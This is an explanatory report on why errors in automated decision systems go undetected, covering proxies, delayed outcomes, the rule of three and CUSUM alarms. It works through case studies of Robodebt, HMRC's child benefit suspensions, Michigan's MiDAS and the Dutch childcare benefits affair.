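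People who appeal also differ from people who do not. They may have stronger cases, more energy, or a doctor with time to write letters. Someone too ill to appeal may go without treatment or pay for it privately, and the insurer's statistics look the same as if the denial had been right.

Auditors at the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General avoided this problem by choosing the cases themselves. For their report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and doctors re-examined 247 randomly chosen denials from one week in June 2019. They estimated that 13.3 per cent of denials at 15 large insurers were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3 per cent). Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of those denials within three months.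 KFF's figures cover different insurers and a different year, but the comparison suggests that the share of appeals overturned could be several times the error rate.

Even when auditors check a random sample of decisions, they need a standard for judging which are correct. In several cases, the auditors could not tell whether Medicare's regulator would have considered a denial improper, because the regulator's guidance on insurers' internal criteria was too vague.

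Newer data may not do much to reveal wrong decisions. US insurers must now publish the percentage of appealed denials that they overturn, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that they do not have to say how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports zero successful appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none. An organisation can also repeatedly lose appeals without questioning the rule it used to make the decisions, as the Australian government did with tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

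### Outcomes that arrive years later

Some outcomes appear too late for anyone to prevent much harm. A lender that makes five-year loans needs five years to see all the defaults in its first batch. If it replaces its scoring program every year, it will retire each program before it knows how well that program worked.

Early results can also be misleading. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers will eventually default, but only a fifth of them in the first year. A lender that counts every borrower who hasn't yet defaulted as a success will record a default rate of 2 per cent after a year. A program trained on those records will rate risky borrowers as safe, particularly those who tend to default late.

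A lender can get an earlier warning by comparing loans of the same age. If 1 per cent of last year's borrowers had defaulted after six months and 2 per cent of this year's have, something may be wrong, though the lender doesn't yet know how many will eventually default. The comparison assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed. If the same share of borrowers default but do so sooner, the lender will wrongly conclude that the loans have got worse, and if borrowers default later, it will miss a real increase in defaults.

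Public bodies face the same delay when the evidence comes from an audit. The HHS Office of Inspector General collected its case files about three months after the June 2019 denials and published its findings in April 2022, nearly three years after the patients asked for care. Insurers corrected some denials sooner, but the public and the regulator had to wait for an estimate of how common such denials were.

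### Predictions that produce their own evidence

A prediction can change what happens to a person in a way that makes the prediction appear correct. A lender that scores someone as risky may charge a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, and if the borrower defaults, the lender will count the score as correct. Some borrowers who defaulted might have repaid a cheaper loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises many predictive methods for treating outcomes as if they were independent of the decisions that came before them.

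A prediction can also change what an organisation checks without changing anything else. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are overpaid in each of two districts, North and South. Out of habit, the benefits office reviews 900 claims a month in North and 100 in South, so it finds 45 overpayments in North and 5 in South. It then adopts a program that allocates reviews according to where past overpayments were found. The program assigns 900 reviews to North again, and the next month North again accounts for 90 per cent of the overpayments found, so the forecast comes true even though both districts have the same overpayment rate.

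The office could discover this by dividing the overpayments found in each district by the number of reviews there, which gives 5 per cent in both. This check works because the office reviews some claims in South. If it stopped reviewing them, it would have no evidence about South that could contradict the program.

A child welfare agency that uses a program to decide which families to investigate may not notice when the program wrongly passes over a family. Courts and agencies place children in foster care mostly after an investigation, so they will place few children from the families the program passes over. The low number of placements can then look like evidence that the program was right.

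A correct prediction can also look wrong if someone acts on it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to identify failing child maintenance arrangements, which prompts a caseworker to step in. If the arrangement then survives, the prediction looks like a false alarm. To tell a false alarm from a successful intervention, the department has to compare these cases with similar ones that no caseworker contacted. Without that comparison, an agency might abandon a good model because caseworkers prevented the failures it predicted.

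### Measures that improve while the service gets worse

Managers usually judge a program by a proxy because they cannot measure what they want. A benefits office might count the debts it raises because it does not know how many people owe money. Suppose it raises 1,000 debts a month, of which 900 are genuine. After a change to the program, it raises 3,000, of which 1,200 are genuine. The count has tripled, but the number of false debts has risen from 100 to 1,800. Managers who see only the count would think the program had improved. A measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

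Published figures on prior authorisation have a similar weakness. KFF notes that an insurer may have a high approval rate because it requires permission for many services that it almost always approves. For example, if an insurer that denies 10 of 100 requests starts to require permission for another 100 routine treatments and approves them all, its denial rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, even though it still denies the same 10 requests.

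KFF also notes that some insurers exempt doctors from prior authorization if they nearly always approve those doctors' requests. This spares the doctors paperwork, but it removes easy approvals from the statistics, so the insurer's denial rate rises. A regulator who ranked insurers by denial rate would then penalise this improvement.

A machine-learning model can be built on a bad proxy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* mentions using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. Care for people who struggle to reach a doctor costs little, however ill they are. A model trained on cost will give them low scores, and if a hospital uses the scores to offer extra help, they won't receive it. Their care will probably continue to cost little. A test of how well the model predicts cost would show that it is accurate, and further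 training would improve its predictions of cost rather than need.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

An organisation that can verify outcomes may still have too few of them. Suppose it checks *n* decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The highest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

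*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 verified decisions contain no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 per cent (3/300). To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an organisation needs about 30,000 verified decisions without an error, which would take almost three years at 200 a week. A single error along the way would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

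An office that has made 30,000 decisions and received no complaints has not shown that its decisions were right, because people may not know that a decision was wrong or may be unable to challenge it. The office has to verify the decisions, and the cases it verifies must resemble the ones that matter. Suppose a program sometimes misreads the wages of people paid every four weeks, and only 300 of the 30,000 tested claimants are paid that way. Finding no errors among those 300 shows only that the error rate for this group is probably below 1 per cent.

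This reasoning fails when decisions share a fault, because the formula multiplies the chance of one correct decision by itself *n* times, which is valid only if decisions succeed or fail independently. The program described earlier, which has a 1 per cent annual chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, could process 30,000 claims correctly in a normal year. Those claims count as only one successful test for this fault, because it would have affected either all of them or none. By the rule of three, the agency would need about 300 fault-free years to show that the annual chance of the fault is no more than 1 per cent.

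Agencies cannot wait 300 years, and the program would change in that time anyway. Each change to the software or the law can introduce a fault that earlier cases could not have revealed. Agencies therefore have to look for shared faults in other ways, such as reading the code, testing unusual inputs or asking what all the decisions have in common.

A long period without apparent errors may also make people less likely to look for them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory use encourages more reliance, while severe failures are too infrequent to correct it. They also worry about errors that look plausible enough to become part of normal work, and about systems that weaken an organisation's ability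 to notice errors. Their article is a perspective piece and does not measure how common these problems are, but simple arithmetic supports part of their concern. A hundred good results in a row can feel like strong evidence, yet they do not rule out an error rate of 3 per cent.

### How the mistakes add up

The harm from a persistent fault depends on how long it runs as well as how often it strikes. If volume and error rate stay constant,

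wrong decisions = decisions per week × error rate × weeks of delay

A program that makes 20,000 decisions a week with an error rate of 5 per cent gets 1,000 wrong each week. If nobody who can stop it learns of the fault for 26 weeks, it will make 26,000 wrong decisions. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it would take 130 weeks to make as many. Halving the delay prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate, and may be easier.

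Wrong decisions also accumulate while the office waits for outcomes. If the first verified outcome takes a year to arrive, the formula gives 52,000 wrong decisions by the same program before anyone could have evidence from outcomes, however carefully the office watches. More accumulate while staff confirm and repair the fault.

The HHS Office of Inspector General also estimated from a sample that 15 insurers had denied 1,631 requests that met Medicare's rules in one week, which would come to 84,812 over a year at the same rate. It also found a programming mistake in one insurer's claims system. The system was supposed to send claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers to a member of staff. Instead, it picked a number itself, so a physical therapist in the insurer's network appeared to be outside it. The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked about that claim, which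 was worth $108, and told them that the same fault may have affected 163 others.

This was a badly programmed rule, with no sign of machine learning. The fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the claim had not been in a random sample.

### Alarms that watch for a change

When verified outcomes arrive regularly, an office can use them to raise an alarm. The simplest alarm goes off after one bad week, but a moderate rise in errors may never produce a week that looks very bad. A sequential alarm adds up evidence from week to week. A well-known version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s.

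Suppose the office verifies 100 randomly chosen decisions a week. It normally finds 2 errors and wants to know quickly if the average rises to 5. It keeps a running score. Each week it adds the number of errors found, *x*, and subtracts 3, an allowance between the normal and the worrying level. If the result is below zero, it sets the score to zero:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + *x* − 3)

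If the office finds 2, 1, 4, 2, 6 and 5 errors in six successive weeks, the score goes 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, 5. While the program works normally, the score tends to fall back to zero. When the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the score climbs by an average of 2 a week. Without the floor at zero, a year of good results would build up a large negative score, and errors from a new fault would have to cancel it before the alarm could sound.

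The office must choose the score at which to investigate. A low threshold catches a fault sooner but produces more false alarms. Assuming that errors are independent and that the score is at zero when the fault begins, the averages are as follows:

| Alarm threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a 5% error rate | Wrong decisions by then, at 20,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 2.1 | 2,100 |
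| 5 | 206 | 3.1 | 3,100 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts false alarms to about a fifth, but adds a week of delay and 1,000 wrong decisions. Which threshold is better depends on how much work and disruption an investigation causes and how much harm a wrong decision does. An office that stops all payments at each alarm will want few false alarms, because each one delays payments to everyone. An office where two people can investigate by reading files for an afternoon can use the lower threshold. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously if too many are false.

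Even in this small example, adding up evidence across weeks detects the fault sooner. An alarm that sounded whenever a single week had 7 or more errors would give a false alarm about every 246 weeks, slightly less often than CUSUM with a threshold of 5, but would take 4.3 weeks on average to detect the fault.

Both alarms depend on the outcomes fed into them. If outcomes take a year to arrive, CUSUM will detect the fault about 55 weeks after it began, after the program has made 55,000 wrong decisions. A lender that feeds in only the results of loans it approved will never get an alarm about wrong refusals. If the fault was there from the first day, the office may mistake its effects for the normal level, unless it checked early cases against the correct answers.

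An organisation can monitor some warning signs without waiting for outcomes. If refusals jump from 8 to 15 per cent overnight, or a data field suddenly comes in blank, someone should investigate. Comparing organisations that do the same job can also help. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing care in June 2024 ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. That range is a good reason to examine the insurers with the highest and lowest rates, but it cannot show which were wrong, since their patients and procedures may differ.

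Retraining a model on new data can also hide a problem. Bücker cites research from 2026 in which retraining raised a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of real cases it catches, fell sharply. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. A model that flags 40 of these and 60 honest claims is 93 per cent accurate. After retraining, it flags only 5 claims, all fraudulent. Its accuracy rises to 95.5 per cent, but its recall falls from 80 to 10 per cent. An office that investigated only flagged claims would find that every flag was correct, and would have no record of the 45 frauds it had missed.

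## How errors in public systems came to light

Statistical alarms detect changes, so they miss a fault that has existed from the first day, and someone has to find it another way. Australia's Robodebt scheme had such a fault. The government designed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, with no machine learning.

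Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had been comparing its records with tax records since 2001. Each year it found about 300,000 discrepancies between what people had declared and what their tax records showed. Staff had to establish what each person had really earned, so they investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Under Robodebt, Centrelink asked the claimant to explain the discrepancy instead. If the claimant did not answer or could not find old payslips, the program spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average. By late 2016 the program could send about 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as staff had previously investigated in a year.

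### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She reports this correctly. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the program divides by 26.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
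|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. On her actual earnings, she was entitled to the full benefit. On the averaged figure, she should have received A$450 less each fortnight, so the program concludes that she owes

13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

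She owes nothing. Under the same simplified rule, anyone who earned more than A$2,600 in the year, all of it while off benefits, would receive a false debt, because A$2,600 averages to A$100 a fortnight. Many people claim benefits because they have worked for only part of the year, so the method failed for a very common kind of claimant.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can miss a real overpayment when earnings vary. A person who is on benefits all year and earns A$200 every other fortnight should lose A$50 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, so the program would find no debt. People receive notices only when the program calculates that they owe money, so complaints could reveal only errors that went against claimants.

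### Five years of warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme drew its first warning before it had raised any debts. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging income did not fit the legislation. Officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, kept developing the scheme. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said that the scheme needed no change in the law. Human Services began trials that year and moved to the automated version in July 2016.

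In early 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rehears welfare decisions, began to rule that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the method. The rulings came from the tribunal's lower level, whose welfare decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. An appeal would have risked a public ruling that applied more widely. People who won escaped their debts, but Centrelink kept sending notices to others.

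The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, reported in April 2017 after many people had complained. He recommended that the department reassess debts, write clearer notices, tell people that averaging might be less accurate, and expand the scheme only after a full evaluation. These recommendations made it easier for people to correct a debt, but the Ombudsman did not settle whether the department could lawfully raise one from an average. A Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold and pointed out that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their earnings.

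Meanwhile, the government's figures made the scheme look successful. In January 2017, after six months of automation, it reported 169,000 notices and A$300 million recovered, and there was talk of extending the method to pensioners. The amount recovered served as a proxy for the amount owed, but it rose whether or not the debts were genuine.

In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, challenged a client's debt in the Federal Court. The department cancelled the debt before the court could rule. In a second case, brought for Deanna Amato, the government agreed in November 2019 to court orders declaring her debt invalid. That month it also stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

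A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal basis. She also criticised four bodies meant to act as checks, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, for failing to hinder the scheme. The Commission referred several people for further investigation.

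If the senior officials who had the 2014 legal advice are counted as able to stop Robodebt, the detection delay was close to zero. Income averaging ended nearly five years after that advice. Officials would have learned little from a better statistical alarm, because their own lawyers had already told them about the problem.

### Counting Robodebt's cost

Published figures for Robodebt seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Some are numbers of debts and others are numbers of people, and the larger sums include money that nobody paid. The Federal Court's June 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement gives the clearest breakdown.

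| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 470,000 | Debts that the government promised in May 2020 to refund in full |
| About 433,000 | People from whom the government had claimed debts based on averaging |
| About 381,000 | Those among them who had paid back some money |
| A$721 million | The first estimate of refunds, from May 2020 |
| A$751 million | The court's figure for money the government had collected |
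| A$1.76 billion | All the debts based on averaging, whether or not people had paid |
| A$1.87 billion | The same debts plus A$112 million in compensation and legal costs |

The debts outnumber the people because one person could receive several. Reports from November 2020 often gave a figure of A$1.2 billion, which also combined refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, but used an early count of the cancelled debts. In October 2022 a new government dropped the cases of another 197,000 people whose debts were still under review. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

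The scheme also failed financially. The 2015 budget projected that it would recover A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the programme and recovered A$785 million, a gain of A$179 million. Refunding A$751 million turned that into a loss of roughly A$570 million, before any compensation. Refunds could not undo all of the harm. In August 2020 a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving notices.

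### Child benefit and the missing return flights

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), found its error much faster, but its programme suspended child benefit payments to almost 24,000 families within three months. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. Parents do not have to reconfirm that they qualify until a child turns 16, so HMRC might keep paying for years after a family moves abroad. To find such families, it asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against air passenger records. The Home Office returned the names of people who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

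According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the programme used data matching, not machine learning. HMRC removed some names, such as those of government staff posted abroad, then suspended the remaining claimants' payments and asked them for proof of residence within a month. If a claimant sent nothing, HMRC ended the payments.

The travel data had known gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so someone who cancels a trip can appear to have left. HMRC at first used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry could appear never to have returned. The same happened to people from Northern Ireland who flew home via Dublin and crossed the land border, where nobody records passengers. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes a woman who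 lost her payments after missing a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But the match and a few basic checks were the only evidence those staff had about where a family lived. For most families, the match determined whether payments stopped, so HMRC had in practice delegated that decision to it, although staff still made the final decision about eligibility.

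### What changed after the pilot

HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first looked up each matched person in PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. They dropped the case if the person seemed to have kept working in the UK.

At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff decided to move this check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full programme, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and considered the check too complicated for them. No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed what dropping the check would do to families.

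Two other changes made things worse. HMRC replaced its letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area with an untested 14-page version containing more than 70 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, so the matches included absences that ended before the child in the claim was born. HMRC had not planned the longer search and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot.

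The National Audit Office compared the results on the same basis, counting every match that HMRC investigated:

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

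In the pilot, HMRC removed the 527 PAYE cases before it suspended any payments. In the rollout, it suspended payments to all 23,794 families and applied a simpler version of the check afterwards. If HMRC had run that check first, about 5,300 families would have kept their payments. Another 8,829 eligible families would still have lost theirs for a time, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries.

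This problem had already appeared in the pilot, when HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 families and 1,411 of them (39 per cent) turned out to be eligible. HMRC still treated the pilot as a success because 61 per cent of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50 per cent for its other child benefit checks. HMRC also forecast savings of £14 for every £1 spent.

The missing PAYE check doesn't explain the whole fall in the ineligible share. Excluding the families that the check removed, 49 per cent of cases in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 61 per cent in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible people through. The longer search period may also have contributed by adding weaker matches.

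HMRC could have found the Northern Ireland problem in the pilot. In *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026), an HMRC director, Jonathan Athow, suggests that the pilot probably covered only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But in the rollout, 744 of 826 Northern Irish claimants (90 per cent) were eligible. At that rate, 126 of the 140 pilot cases would have been eligible, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate of 46 per cent. Unless Northern Irish families fared very differently in the pilot, counting their cases separately would have revealed the problem.

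### Eleven weeks to notice

The first rollout began in the week of 28 July 2025. HMRC opened about 200 to 450 enquiries a week for seven weeks, then scaled up quickly.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 85 | 10 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13 |
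| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16 |

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more cases, so a rising number of calls was not alarming in itself. Calls per open enquiry would have been a better measure, but that rate fell in mid-September as the programme grew, presumably because many families counted as open cases that week had not yet read their letters. By the time the rate rose, HMRC was opening thousands of enquiries a week.

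Other measures did not reveal the problem either. HMRC watched the total number of complaints about child benefit, which did not rise, but with 6.9 million families in the system, complaints from a few thousand could easily go unnoticed. Its managers also tracked how many claims staff had found compliant or non-compliant and how much money the programme had saved, but had no targets for how it treated claimants. According to The Detail, HMRC promised in its data protection assessment to hold weekly meetings that would quickly identify problems and allow staff to halt the programme. A Treasury minister confirmed that teams shared information weekly. But eligible families had a month to send evidence, which staff then had to read, so by the end of October HMRC had closed only about 3,000 of almost 24,000 cases. A slower start would have let more results arrive before HMRC expanded the programme.

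Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, says HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October, which gives a detection delay of about 11 weeks. The National Audit Office points to rising calls and questions from MPs, while The Detail says HMRC changed nothing until The Detail and the Guardian had reported on the families. The press reports and the rise in calls came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how long HMRC would have taken on its own.

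HMRC kept opening enquiries for about two more weeks. It opened the most in the week of 20 October, after it knew about the fault. From that week on it suspended payments to about 5,600 more families, nearly a quarter of the total. It then stopped opening cases, checked PAYE for those already open and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

### Why the share of eligible families kept changing

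Newspapers and MPs gave very different figures for the share of suspended families who were eligible: 15 per cent in November 2025, then 63 per cent, then 71 per cent in January 2026, and finally 59 per cent. The first three were interim counts, and HMRC later found that they were also wrong.

The Treasury Committee (2026), a group of MPs that oversees HMRC, traces the 15 per cent figure to a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, describing the position on 31 October. The figure seems to count families whose payments HMRC had restored by then. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* puts their number at more than 3,600, which is 15 per cent of 23,794. HMRC had not yet decided most of the remaining cases, so the figure did not mean that the other 85 per cent were living abroad.

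By 30 November, HMRC had confirmed 14,994 families (63 per cent) as eligible and 1,019 as ineligible, and 7,781 cases remained open, according to a December answer, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025). A month later, the number confirmed as eligible had reached 17,048, or 71 per cent.

In a letter of September 2026, Marks (2026) restated the earlier months after a review of the data:

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, as restated | Ineligible, as restated | Still open, as restated |
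|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | Over 3,600 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) | 600 | 20,800 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 14,100 (59%) | 9,500 | 100 |

On the restated figures, the number of eligible families rose every month, so the drop from 71 to 59 per cent does not mean that HMRC reversed its decisions on thousands of families. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter, explains that HMRC had wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened. The November and December counts were both too high by about 4,200, which fits a single batch of cases that HMRC counted by mistake.

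By contrast, the number of families HMRC had found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December, only 8 per cent of the cases it had closed, to 9,600 by the end of February. HMRC could clear eligible people quickly, from tax records or a phone call, but had to wait for deadlines to pass before deciding against those who had sent nothing. The cases closed by December therefore made the programme look far less accurate than it was.

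The later numbers also have a weakness, because the 9,600 probably include some people who never replied to HMRC. According to Dunton, Marks told MPs in January that the people in the open cases had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. A family that has emigrated would probably not reply, but a family may also have missed a letter or been too ill to deal with it. By late July 2026 the count had fallen to 9,300, or 39 per cent of the cases, as some people successfully asked HMRC to reconsider. About 14,400 families had turned out to be eligible.

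The April figures differ for a similar reason. The National Audit Office counted 9,010 ineligible claims, while HMRC counted about 9,500. The auditors treated 507 cases as unsettled because HMRC had reopened them at the claimants' request.

### The judgment that the risk was tolerable

The Detail reports that, in an assessment before the rollout, HMRC rated the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable". HMRC also described the possible harm as "minimal" and relied on appeals to correct errors. HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), its agreement with the Home Office, confirms that HMRC registered such an assessment in July 2024 and last reviewed it on 17 June 2025, about a month after the workshop that moved the PAYE check. The memorandum does not give the ratings, so the quoted wording comes from The Detail's account of documents released under freedom of information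 law.

The National Audit Office found a similar judgment in HMRC's separate assessment of equality effects. HMRC expected the programme to include some eligible families, but estimated that they would be less than 1 per cent of all recipients and would find it easy to prove their eligibility. The estimate of their number was correct, since the 14,400 eligible families affected were about 0.2 per cent of the 6.9 million recipients. But this percentage is a poor measure of the programme's accuracy, because dividing mistakes by all recipients can make almost any targeted programme look safe. Among the families whose payments HMRC suspended, about 60 per cent were eligible.

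The rating also did not sufficiently reflect how people would be harmed. HMRC could reverse every suspension and backdate the money, but families that depended on it had to manage without it in the meantime. HMRC had settled 76 per cent of eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, so some families waited for months. It could not calculate the average wait. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it handled more than 22,500 calls.

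By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. It cites the low compensation and the small number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. But people had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, and many may not have tried. The programme saved an estimated £60 million of public money from the first rollout, though HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year.

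When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it restored the PAYE check and gave families at least a month to reply before suspending payments. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and nearly half of the closed cases were ineligible. Most cases were still open, and the share changed considerably at that stage of the first rollout, so the apparent improvement on 39 per cent may not last.

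### Silence as proof in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules to look for fraud. When an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's statements, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the program could record the case as fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. MiDAS also spread a claimant's earnings evenly over three months, which could create the same false discrepancies as Robodebt's averaging.

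Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases by itself. The agency later reviewed its decisions from those 22 months. The program had made 40,195 fraud findings alone, and 85 per cent of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were false. Press reports often give an error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from the first 22,427 computer-only cases the agency reviewed.

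The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement. By then, some people had waited years to clear their names. The agency had treated a missing reply as evidence of intent to deceive, when many claimants had probably never seen the question. HMRC also treated silence as evidence and, when a family did not reply, could end its payments and seek to recover earlier ones.

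### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair involved both a strict legal rule and a machine-learning model. The rule, which officials could apply without any software, caused most of the harm. Parents received a benefit towards childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short might have to repay all of it.

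From 2013 the tax authority also used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score. Staff then investigated those with the highest scores, and the strict rule made the consequences of an investigation severe. One input to the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

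Officials had several chances to stop. In 2014 the tax authority halted payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency, on a general suspicion of fraud. An internal legal memo of March 2017 said that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, but neither led to prompt redress. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, which made it easier for officials to believe they were only applying the law.

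A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The report blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. The state later offered at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognised as victims.

### How long each fault lasted

The dates below are approximate. For Michigan, the table uses the date of the lawsuit, although the agency may have known earlier. For the Netherlands, it follows the 300 families from 2014, because the strict rule was older.

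| Case | Detection delay | Further time until the practice stopped | What lengthened the time | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None, given the advice of 2014 | More than 4 years from the first debts | Officials kept the legal advice quiet and ignored tribunal rulings | A case in the Federal Court |
| HMRC child benefit | 11 weeks | 2 weeks | Outcomes came slowly, and total complaints did not rise | Families lost regular payments at once, and called HMRC, MPs and the press |
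| MiDAS | Up to 18 months | 4 months | Claimants did not see the questionnaires | A federal lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 3 years | About 2½ years | The courts upheld the strict rule | The Ombudsman, MPs and journalists |

HMRC's short delay is not strong evidence that it monitored its system well. A parent notices within weeks when a regular payment stops, and can usually show that the family still lives in Britain. An Australian who received a debt notice about a job from five years earlier might not know whether the debt was genuine, or how to disprove it. HMRC also suspended payments to so many families in a short time that their complaints reached journalists and MPs at the same time. If it had continued at 300 cases a week, the fault would have harmed far fewer families each week, but might have taken longer to attract attention.

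Most of these faults were in fixed rules or in the data, which made them easier to prove once someone looked. Anyone who knew how Robodebt averaged income could show with simple arithmetic that it would produce a false debt for someone who had worked half the year. One such example showed that the method was wrong in every similar case, and a lawyer could check the method against the wording of the Act.

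Errors in a learned model rarely have such a short proof. A high risk score for an honest claimant may be one of the scattered errors that any predictive model makes. To show a systematic error, investigators need the results for many similar people, and those results may be missing for everyone the model did not select. The Dutch data protection authority could object to the use of nationality because it was an explicit input. A model without that input can still treat foreign nationals differently if it uses something closely related to nationality, such as how long a person has lived at an address.

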